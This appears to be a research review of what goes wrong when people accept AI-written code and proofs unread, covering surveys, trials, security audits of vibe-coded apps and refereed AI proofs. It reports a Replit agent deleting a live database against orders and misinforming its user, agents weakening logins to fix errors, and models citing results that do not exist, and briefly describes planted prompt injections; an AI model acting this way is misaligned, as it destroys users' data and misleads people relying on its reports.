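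*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when they had other tasks, and paid less attention to a warning each time it reappeared. Something similar happened at the company that doubled its output, where the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. But reviewers would also behave this way if they were simply short of time, or had sensibly decided to read only the risky changes.

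Programmers also have to decide what an agent may do while it works. It may ask for permission to run a command or open a file, and these actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents gave such approvals more often than those who didn't. Knowing the danger evidently wasn't enough to make people careful, although the heaviest users of agents may hear about more incidents.

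The researchers discarded most of the 583 responses, largely because people had finished too quickly. One discarded response contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which was apparently written by a chatbot and submitted unread.

However, in records from millions of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, which Wu and colleagues also cite, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than others did, even though they also more often let it act without asking for approval. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble, which may be a better use of their attention.

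None of these studies tested automation bias directly. A direct test would involve planting mistakes in some code, telling half the readers that an AI wrote it and the other half that a colleague did, and counting how many mistakes each group missed. The closest is Zi and colleagues' study of students in a first programming course, which Fawzy and colleagues describe. The students succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-written code. Zi and colleagues attributed this to automation bias, unfamiliar coding styles and lack of experience.

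### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something to finish. Each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

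Half the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full solution to either task. The other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they could read Trio code, find errors in it and explain Trio's main concepts.

Those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The widest gap in scores was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Debugging is also one of the skills people need to supervise AI-written code.

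Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups according to how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
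| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The third group came closest to Karpathy's habit of pasting error messages back into the chat, and it was the slowest and scored the lowest. The twelve people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who worked without AI. Two of those twelve had the AI write the code first, as the first group did, but then asked it questions until they understood the code.

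These results don't establish that asking for explanations prevents the loss, because nobody assigned people to the groups at random and some of the groups are tiny. People who ask about concepts may be better at learning new libraries anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign AI users to ask for explanations or not.

The main result has limits too. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objected that readers were treating it as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later. They were also told to work as fast as possible, which gave them a reason not to stop and learn. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's summary of the trial, predicts that agents, which the trial didn't test, will have a larger effect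 than this chat assistant because they leave people with even less to do.

The trial also measured whether people picked up a new skill, so it doesn't show what happens to skills they already had. Someone who has written Python for ten years and then stops reading code might forget very little, or might slowly get worse at spotting mistakes.

Longer-term evidence is still indirect. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. People can use AI on the site, but not at the supervised international contests that some of them try to enter. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI although only one has become more skilled, because one used it alongside practice and the other used it to avoid practising. The records are consistent with the supervised contests admitting the first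 kind of user and screening out the second, but Yao didn't control how anyone practised. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that whether AI is eroding skills across the population can't be determined from existing data, because companies record what people do with AI but not what they can do without it.

### Feeling faster

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described such work, and some said they had learned new skills. They may well have, but programmers have been badly wrong about how AI affects their own work.

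The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developers could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

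Three-quarters of these developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they were not vibe coding. Their tools dated from early 2025 and are now far out of date, which makes the slowdown weak evidence about programmers today. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how they thought AI had affected their speed and how it actually had. If people can misjudge their own speed that badly, they probably can't reliably judge how much they have learned either.

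METR tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with newer tools. The ten developers who returned finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones an estimated 4% faster, but the range of uncertainty for both estimates included a 9% slowdown. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial's estimates.

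In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR (2026) suspects that some of these answers are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. At the company that doubled its output, the more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that AI increased each developer's pull requests about 1.5 times. This figure is measured, but it covers only the number of pull requests, not their value.

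### Cognitive debt

Some developers in METR's first trial knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One explained that the AI didn't know it had to keep a particular line for "this weird case of backwards compatibility". Naur would have called this knowledge part of the programmer's theory of the program. Such unwritten knowledge may be one reason AI seems to help less with old code. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was about 12%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Michels and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that real gains on new code shrink or reverse on mature code.

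Cognitive debt grows when people stop acquiring this kind of knowledge. The name is modelled on technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. Code can be clean and well tested and still carry cognitive debt, because people don't understand it. Accepting one change unread causes little trouble, but after fifty, someone who needs to fix a fault has to work out what all fifty did, and the later ones may depend on the earlier ones. The reasons for the changes may also be lost, if they were only in a chat that nobody kept.

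Cognitive debt differs from losing a skill because it is specific to a system. An excellent programmer can have a lot of it on one system and little on another, and a beginner who has read every line of a small program has none. People can also remove it later by reading the code or having an AI explain it.

In a team, the debt depends on how many people have read each change. Programmers learn what their colleagues have built partly through code review. When a company merges a third of its pull requests without human review, at most one person may understand each of them, and perhaps nobody does if an agent wrote the code. A steady rate of reverted changes can't rule this out, because it measures whether the code works, not who could explain it.

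Few studies have tested the idea directly, and the results differ. A paper by He and colleagues cites work by Martin-Lopez and colleagues in which AI-generated code weakened developers' understanding and sense of owning the code. It also cites *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which found no loss of maintainability when new developers took over code that others had written with AI's help. This is good evidence that such code needn't be harder for a newcomer to work on. But newcomers start without a theory of the program whether or not AI helped write it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original developers would have understood their own program better if they had written it without AI.

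## What goes wrong in software that nobody has read?

Software that nobody has read usually does what its user asked for. Its worst faults tend to be missing protections, such as a rule about who may see which records, and ordinary use doesn't reveal them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 public apps written almost entirely by AI and found security flaws in 91% of them. The audit didn't include hand-written apps for comparison, and there is little good evidence on whether they would have done better.

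### A missing rule

People who ask an AI model for a program say what it should do, but rarely what it must never do. Someone who asks for a page where customers can see their bookings probably won't add that customers mustn't see each other's, because it seems too obvious to mention. The model may or may not include that restriction, and the page will look the same either way.

Suppose a dog groomer vibe codes a booking app. The app keeps names, phone numbers, addresses and appointments in a database table, with one row for each booking. Code in the customer's browser asks the database directly for the rows it needs. When customer 17 logs in, the browser sends the first of these requests, shown here in simplified form:

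```
bookings where customer = 17
bookings
```

The second request asks for every row. Anyone can send it by copying the first one from their browser and deleting the end. The database will answer unless it has a rule saying which user may read which rows. Programmers call this row-level security, and once the groomer switches it on for the table, one line is enough:

`create policy own_rows on bookings for select using (customer = auth.uid())`

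Without that rule, every feature still works. Customers log in, see their own bookings and change them. The groomer could use the app every day for a year and notice nothing wrong. A test that logs in as customer 17 and checks that the right bookings appear would also pass.

When a rule is too strict, customers get an empty page and complain, but a rule that is too loose causes no visible trouble. If the groomer only pastes complaints and error messages into the chat, the model will loosen rules that are too strict, and nothing will prompt it to tighten the others. Karpathy's loop therefore leaves behind mostly faults that people can't see.

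Many apps made with Lovable, a Swedish service that builds web apps from a chat, had this flaw. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, says that in March 2025 he altered a request on one Lovable-built site and received the e-mail addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's public showcase and changed their database requests to try to retrieve everything. They found inadequate access rules in 170 of the apps, about 10%.

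The accessible data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. Palmer doesn't say that all 170 apps exposed personal data, though people often quote the number that way. The script never logged in, so it could also have missed tables that only appear after a login. Palmer worked for Replit, one of Lovable's competitors.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether an app had a row-level rule, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. In May he returned to the first site and removed the part of a request that identified the user. He could then read the data again, and he also added a record marked as paid, though he had paid nothing.

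The flaw is in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

### Two hundred public apps

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in the projects they work on. They found 74,800 projects and kept those with enough code, documentation and history to look like real applications. They counted an app as vibe-coded if AI had made the first commit (saved change) and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 apps, of which 8,695 were web apps. Of the web apps, 984 were live, and the researchers audited a random 200 of these.

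Deng and colleagues' rule measures who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it. A programmer who read every line and told Claude to fix each mistake would still have counted. They think review was unlikely, because a typical app had about 8,000 lines and went from first to last change in about eight days. But a determined person can read a thousand lines a day, so someone could have read a typical app in that time.

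Two AI agents each examined every app using two different sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 reports. After the researchers merged duplicates and dropped anything not introduced by the AI that wrote the app, 2,125 suspected flaws remained. Another agent traced how an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently inspected the code and the site, and kept the 1,186 flaws that both thought an attacker could exploit. To check for missed flaws, two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the audit's results and found nothing new.

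Of the 200 apps, 182 had at least one flaw, and half of those had six or more. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical, 47% high and 9% low. Broken access control, the kind of flaw in the groomer's app, was the most common and affected 64% of the apps. In 54%, a visitor could type text that the app treated as code or as a database command, and 52% failed to check properly who a user was. Longer apps had more flaws in total but fewer per thousand lines.

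The researchers also went through the history of each flaw to work out how it had got there.

| How the flaw arose | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The request didn't mention a safety requirement | 658 | A page displays text from outside without first making it harmless |
| The design suited a demonstration | 174 | The app "encrypts" login tokens with a code that anyone can reverse |
| The agent added a protection in some places only | 110 | New parts of an app require a key, but 11 older functions don't |
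| A bug fix weakened a protection | 100 | The agent gets round a login error by adding a second login with a fixed password |
| The agent left a step to the user | 72 | The user publishes backup files that contain customers' details |
| The agent never finished a task | 50 | The login accepts any password, with a note to add the check later |
| The agent invented a technical fact | 13 | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
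| The user asked for something unsafe | 9 | The user wants a secret key hidden in the code with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

More than half of the flaws arose in the same way as the groomer's. People wouldn't notice the unfinished login in use either, because customers who type the right password get in as expected, but it also lets in anyone who knows a customer's e-mail address. Invented functions cause few flaws because most of them crash the program, and then somebody asks for a fix. In the table's example, other code caught the error, so the app kept running without encrypting anything.

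The researchers' 91% figure includes weaknesses such as poor security logging, which don't expose anything by themselves. An app can also have a serious flaw but hold nothing worth stealing. RedAccess, a security company, said in May 2026 that it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Replit and similar services. According to Michels and colleagues, about 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. That is a vendor's figure, and it measures something quite different from the audit, but it suggests that the share of apps that leak company secrets can be much smaller than the share with a flaw.

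### Asking for safer code

If flaws arise because nobody asked for safety, asking for it might prevent some of them. Deng and colleagues tested this with 70 of the flaws they found. They restored each app to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, without naming the danger. They did this three times in each of eight set-ups, for 1,680 runs in total, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back.

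| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert, mid-range model | 26% |
| Same request, weaker model | 40% |
| Same request, stronger model | 26% |
| Detailed technical instructions | 46% |
| Request for well-structured code | 23% |
| Request that the agent review its changes | 24% |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 11% |
| Standard security instructions added to the agent | 12% |

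Telling the agent that the code should be ready for production more than halved the number of flaws that came back. The model could evidently write the safe version in many of these cases but didn't by default. Detailed technical instructions made things much worse. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement about security. So someone who can specify how a feature should work, but doesn't know what could go wrong with it, might get less safe code than a beginner would.

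In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent recognised the risk but left the flaw in. It often wrote a warning or a comment in the code, which is no help to someone who doesn't read it.

The researchers chose features that had already gone wrong once, so the 26% doesn't measure how often agents introduce flaws in general. Chance also affected the results. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, the three identical attempts didn't all turn out the same way. Someone who vibe codes a feature gets just one such attempt and has no simple way to tell whether it introduced a flaw.

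### Invented packages and agents that act

Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the mistake is harmless. But an attacker who notices that models keep inventing a particular name can register it and publish malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Reading the AI-written code may not reveal the problem, because the name looks plausible, so someone has to look up who published the package.

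In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) draw 21 threats, including this one, from 142 studies of AI-assisted programming. They sort uses of AI into six levels, from a tool that completes the current line to an agent that starts maintenance work on its own. They use "vibe coding" loosely, to include people who review the code.

They think the danger changes most at two of these levels. At level 3, the agent starts running commands and installing packages, so a mistake can damage the programmer's computer before anyone has used the program. At level 4, the person approves only the finished result, so the agent can choose, install and run an invented package before anybody sees its name.

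Agents also read files, web pages and bug reports, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of these. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences rely on a model to judge, for instance, whether an instruction or a command looks safe. An attacker who can fool a model once may fool it again when it does the checking. The researchers call for limits on an agent's actions that apply regardless of the model's output, more like the database rule in the groomer's app.

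### Copies and repairs

Unread code can also be hard to change. For example, an agent that doesn't find the existing function for calculating a delivery date may write a second one. Both work, but months later somebody reports that deliveries ignore public holidays. The agent corrects one copy, and the parts of the app that use the other still give the wrong date. A person who knew the program would have remembered the other copy or wouldn't have allowed it. The 110 flaws that arose from partly added protections are examples of this problem in security.

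The best-known figures on duplication come from GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code. Michels and colleagues report that GitClear examined 153 million changed lines from 2021 to 2024. Duplicated code increased about fourfold, while refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) fell from 25% of changes to under 10%. One would expect this if writing new code had become much easier than understanding old code. But GitClear tracked code in general and did not compare AI-written code with the rest, and nearly all of the period came before agents were in wide use.

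In more recent figures from Faros AI, another vendor, 22,000 developers completed 34% more tasks, but bugs rose by 54% and incidents per pull request more than tripled. A study by He and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found no such increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. Both results could be right, because they use different measures and cover different companies. However, a vendor that sells a remedy has a reason to publicise the worse result.

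Duplication also matters less if an agent can find and update every copy by itself. Current agents can search a whole code base in seconds, which a person can't, but in the audited apps they often hadn't found and updated every copy.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 an agent on Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, after he had told it not to make any changes. It also misinformed him about whether he could recover the data. Reading the app's code wouldn't have prevented this, though people often cite it as a vibe-coding disaster. The agent did the damage by running a command, which needn't appear anywhere in the finished program. The incident is therefore better evidence about how much access to give an agent than about unread code. People delete live databases by accident too, and the usual protections are to keep development tools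 away from live data and to have backups.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a much clearer case. Its creator had said publicly that he wrote none of its code. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that its database had no row-level security, the same omission as in the groomer's app. According to Michels and colleagues, this exposed 1.5 million login tokens and about 4.75 million database records.

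Even reading Moltbook's code line by line might not have revealed the fault. The database requests would have looked normal because the fault was a missing rule, and to notice it, a reader had to ask who else could send those requests. Naur's test of understanding is whether a person can justify why each part of a program is the way it is. Applying that test would have led a reader to the question much sooner than checking the code for mistakes. Someone who wrote Moltbook by hand without knowing about row-level security could have made the same error.

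The third incident involved rsync, a free program for copying files that many people use for backups. Version 3.4.3, released on 20 May 2026 to fix security flaws, broke some users' incremental backups, which copy only the files that have changed. These users then noticed dozens of recent changes credited to "tridge and claude". Tridge is Andrew Tridgell, who maintains rsync and was one of its original authors. An angry GitHub complaint with "vibe" in its title spread widely, but *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026) points out that it contained no bug report or technical content.

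Tridgell replied in a blog post that he had used AI to add tests and extra layers of protection. He also said that openrsync, an alternative that some users were considering, failed the new tests. On 8 June he released version 3.4.4 to fix the problems. The notice on rsync's website (2026) attributes them partly to tests that weren't broad enough to catch them.

None of this shows that Tridgell hadn't read the code. Few people are more likely to understand rsync, and the shared credit on a change doesn't show who checked what. Earlier security fixes to rsync had also broken things. In August 2022, before coding agents existed, McGinty (2022) complained in *Latest CVE-2022-29154 patch seems to cause other bugs* that one security change had caused several new bugs. In January 2025, before the changes credited to Claude, a Debian user posted *A warning about rsync in stable* (2025) because a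 security update had broken an option that some people's backups may have relied on.

*Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, an amateur analysis, counts bugs per ten changes in each release. It reportedly found no significant increase in the releases that Claude contributed to, but commenters disputed how it assigned bugs to releases. The simplest explanation for the bugs is that security fixes to an old program often break uses that its tests don't cover, whoever writes the fixes. Tridgell's project seems to have drawn that conclusion, since the release notes for rsync 3.5.0 list 33 security fixes, each with a test that fails on the old code.

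### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

Georgia Tech's SSLab counts published vulnerabilities that it can trace to AI-written code. Its *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

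The lab found 78 cases among the 46,831 security notices it scanned, but it can only count cases in which an AI tool left clear traces. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the Georgia Tech researcher Hanqing Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent program that appears to be heavily vibe-coded. It has more than 300 security notices, and the lab could confirm AI's involvement in only about 20. Zhao estimates that the real total is 5 to 10 times what the lab detects.

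Even ten times 78 would be less than 2% of the notices. But nobody knows what share of the software was AI-written, so this doesn't show that AI-written code is safer than other code. The notices also mostly concern software that many people install, so a leak of bookings from the groomer's app would probably never appear in the list. The rise since January could reflect more AI-written code, more flaws in it, or better detection.

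In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.8 problems in those written partly by AI and 6.5 in the others. Security problems were about 1.6 times as common in the AI group. As Michels and colleagues note, CodeRabbit inferred who had written the code from credits attached to the changes, so some AI-written code probably ended up in the human group. That would mean the real gap is larger. But the AI-written changes may also have been bigger, or for different kinds of work, which could make the gap misleading.

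Veracode, which sells security testing, gives models programming tasks and checks their code for common flaws. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that the code passed 56% of the time, up from 55% a year earlier. The best model in the summer of 2026 passed 68% of the time. Claude and GPT-6 lead the newest results, but *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes progress as slow. Over the same period, models have become much better at writing code that works. Security may have lagged because it's harder to score a model on whether its code is safe than on whether it works. Veracode's figures don't include people doing the same tasks, so they can't show whether people would pass more often.

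*Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, summarises an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests wrote code with fewer flaws. The assistant used an early OpenAI coding model that is now far out of date, so we can infer little about the security of code from current models. Users may still be overconfident, though, since overconfidence depends on the people as well as the model.

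Deng and colleagues point out that ordinary programming teams also forget their plans and leave temporary code behind. These teams catch many of their mistakes in code review and pre-release checks, but most vibe-coded apps go through neither. Some of the flaws in the 200 apps may therefore come from skipping those steps, and a person who wrote an app alone in eight days and published it immediately might have left many of the same ones.

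Whether AI-written code is less safe in practice also depends on what people would have used instead. At a software company, the alternative may be code that one colleague wrote and another reviewed. The dog groomer could not have written an app, and would have used either a paper diary, which nobody can read over the internet, or an established booking service, whose programmers should know that each customer must see only their own bookings.

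## What goes wrong in proofs that nobody has read?

A proof that nobody has read may contain a false step, prove an easier statement than the one asked for, or repeat a result already published. It may also be correct but too badly written to use. AI-written proofs in ordinary mathematical language have had all four problems. When experts refereed 39 such proofs in June 2026, they passed 17. Models have improved since then, but their incorrect proofs can still look much like correct ones.

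### First Proof

The most careful evidence comes from First Proof, a series of tests that use problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions in February, most of them lemmas, smaller results that help to prove a larger one. Each question already had a proof by one of the eleven organisers, about five pages long or less. These proofs had never been online, so a model couldn't look them up. The organisers posted them in encrypted form and gave everyone until 13 February to try the questions.

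Nobody formally graded the answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*, the organisers found some of them nearly impossible to vet and couldn't always tell how much a mathematician had helped the AI. In the later rounds, they ran the AI systems themselves, gave them no human help, and recruited about 30 expert referees.

| Round (2026) | Longest human proof | Who ran the AI | Result |
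|---|---|---|---|
| February | About 5 pages | Anyone | Public models solved 3 of 10 problems; Google and OpenAI solved 8, at least partly |
| June | 8 pages | The organisers | 17 of 39 answers passed; some system solved each of 7 problems |
| October | 12 pages | The organisers | The best system solved 9 of 10 problems; some system solved each of the 10 |

The February figures come from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the June round in detail in *First Proof Second Batch*. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that call public models many times and try to check the results. At least two referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it.

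The referees judged five answers essentially flawless, twelve in need of minor revisions, and three in need of major revisions. They rejected the other nineteen. An answer with a mistake still passed if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

At least five of the 22 failed answers came with an admission that they were incomplete, so a user could have set them aside without an expert's help, but several others looked like finished proofs.

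### A false step

One of the June problems starts with weights that add up to 1. Keep each weight with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find the values of p for which the kept weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two weights must be kept to reach a total of 0.4. The probability of that is 0.352, so p = 0.4 fails.

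The mathematicians who set the problem could prove that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works, by connecting the problem to a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. They suspect that reaching 1/3 is about as hard as proving the conjecture. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof for 1/3 relied on two lemmas, which it attributed to published papers. The referees found neither lemma in those papers, and noted that even a slightly weaker version of one would be a form of another open conjecture. A system from UCLA relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them.

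ChatGPT made a subtler mistake when it had to prove that a randomly changing system has at most one long-run equilibrium. The proof needed a result to hold at every point, but the theorem ChatGPT cited guarantees it only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as they are negligible in total. (In this sense almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, but 1/2 isn't.) Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

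The conclusion was true, and another system proved it by a new method that impressed the referees. Someone who couldn't follow either argument would have seen two confidently written proofs of the same true theorem.

Other false steps are much easier to catch. In a problem about four-dimensional boxes, a system from Princeton wrote two inequalities on the first page of its proof. Doubling every edge of the boxes multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size.

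The referees often found that the AI explained the routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes calling it "standard". One rejected answer was generally lucid and readable, but its most important part was a single vague paragraph that cited irrelevant books and papers. Skimming is therefore a poor way to check an AI-written proof, because most of what the reader sees will be careful and correct.

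### An easier theorem, or an invented one

A proof can be correct at every step and still not prove what somebody asked for, and a reader who checks only the steps will find nothing wrong. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to prove that infinitely many even numbers are sums of two primes, because adding 3 to any odd prime gives such a number, but this does not prove the conjecture.

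The UCLA system did something similar with the problem about boxes, set by Larry Guth of MIT. Guth asked for a proof of what must be true of two four-dimensional boxes if a certain kind of map takes one onto the other without increasing any area. The system proved only a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered Guth's question by quoting a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement. The rest of the proof followed trivially. All three referees noticed, but someone who checked only the reasoning and trusted the citation would have accepted the proof. In another problem, the Princeton system invented a definition of the main concept and cited a paper that predates the concept in that setting.

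### A known result

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. These are questions that Paul Erdős left behind, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists them. Bloom objected to the post (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*), and Weil deleted it. According to *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), the model had only found answers already on the internet.

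The mistake was about who had solved the problems, and didn't necessarily affect the proofs. Finding a forgotten solution is also useful, since a list of open problems includes only the solutions its maintainer knows about. But a person who accepts a proof without understanding it will find it hard to notice that it closely follows somebody else's.

This happened in First Proof too. Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them didn't cite his paper, even though they kept his labels B, T, D and H. The referees passed all three answers because the mathematics was right, but Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have rejected one of the two without citations immediately if a person had submitted it.

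AI has since solved Erdős problems that were really open. Besides the one about unit distances, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists problems 146, 180 and 183. To find out how often this works, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two, and the other models solved none. The test accepted only formal proofs, so plausible but wrong proofs didn't count. Someone who asked for 68 proofs in prose and believed them all might end up with two correct proofs and dozens of wrong ones, unless the model reported its failures.

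The low rate also matters when reading individual announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", so readers can't work out how often a model succeeds.

### A correct proof that is hard to use

One question in the June round was whether a certain geometric object can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems correctly found that it can't. The referees agreed that the UCLA system's proof was right but unfit to publish, because it was far too long and used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees had to guess the meaning from the original problem before they could check the argument.

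The AI's answer to another problem took the right approach but had gaps and was so confusing that only a few specialists could follow it. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it. The original author had expected a good graduate student to take two or three weeks to prove the result and write it up, so the AI's draft might still have saved some time, but only for someone who already knew the subject.

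Even the best proofs could be unhelpful. One passed as essentially flawless, but a referee wrote that it followed the human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Such a proof establishes the theorem but leaves almost all of what Tao calls digestion to the reader.

Correctness seems to have improved faster than writing. According to First Proof (2026), a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in the October round, but a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and only four of its ten answers had adequate citations. The organisers took marks off for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem unanswered when they had no good answer. The results on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) show that one of the five systems, Anthropic's Siege, left some problems unanswered.

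*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, describes how such proofs are checked. Someone has to read the proof, make sure that the conditions of every cited result hold, compare the claim with the original problem, and rewrite the argument clearly. Each step would have caught some of the failures above, but none would have caught them all.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

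On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

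About 42% of the results in OpenAI's release of 722 AI math manuscripts came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The company withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after the release (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

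All three failed because of one wrong sign. For example, if −x is at most −3, then x is at least 3, but someone who loses track of the signs may conclude that x is at most 3. Any later step that needs x to be small is then unsupported, as is any other paper that relies on that step.

*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives OpenAI's explanation. The wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a related construction. The article doesn't identify who found the error, which would be useful to know. If an outside reader found it within a day, that would be encouraging evidence for public scrutiny. If OpenAI found it, that would suggest the company had published before it finished checking.

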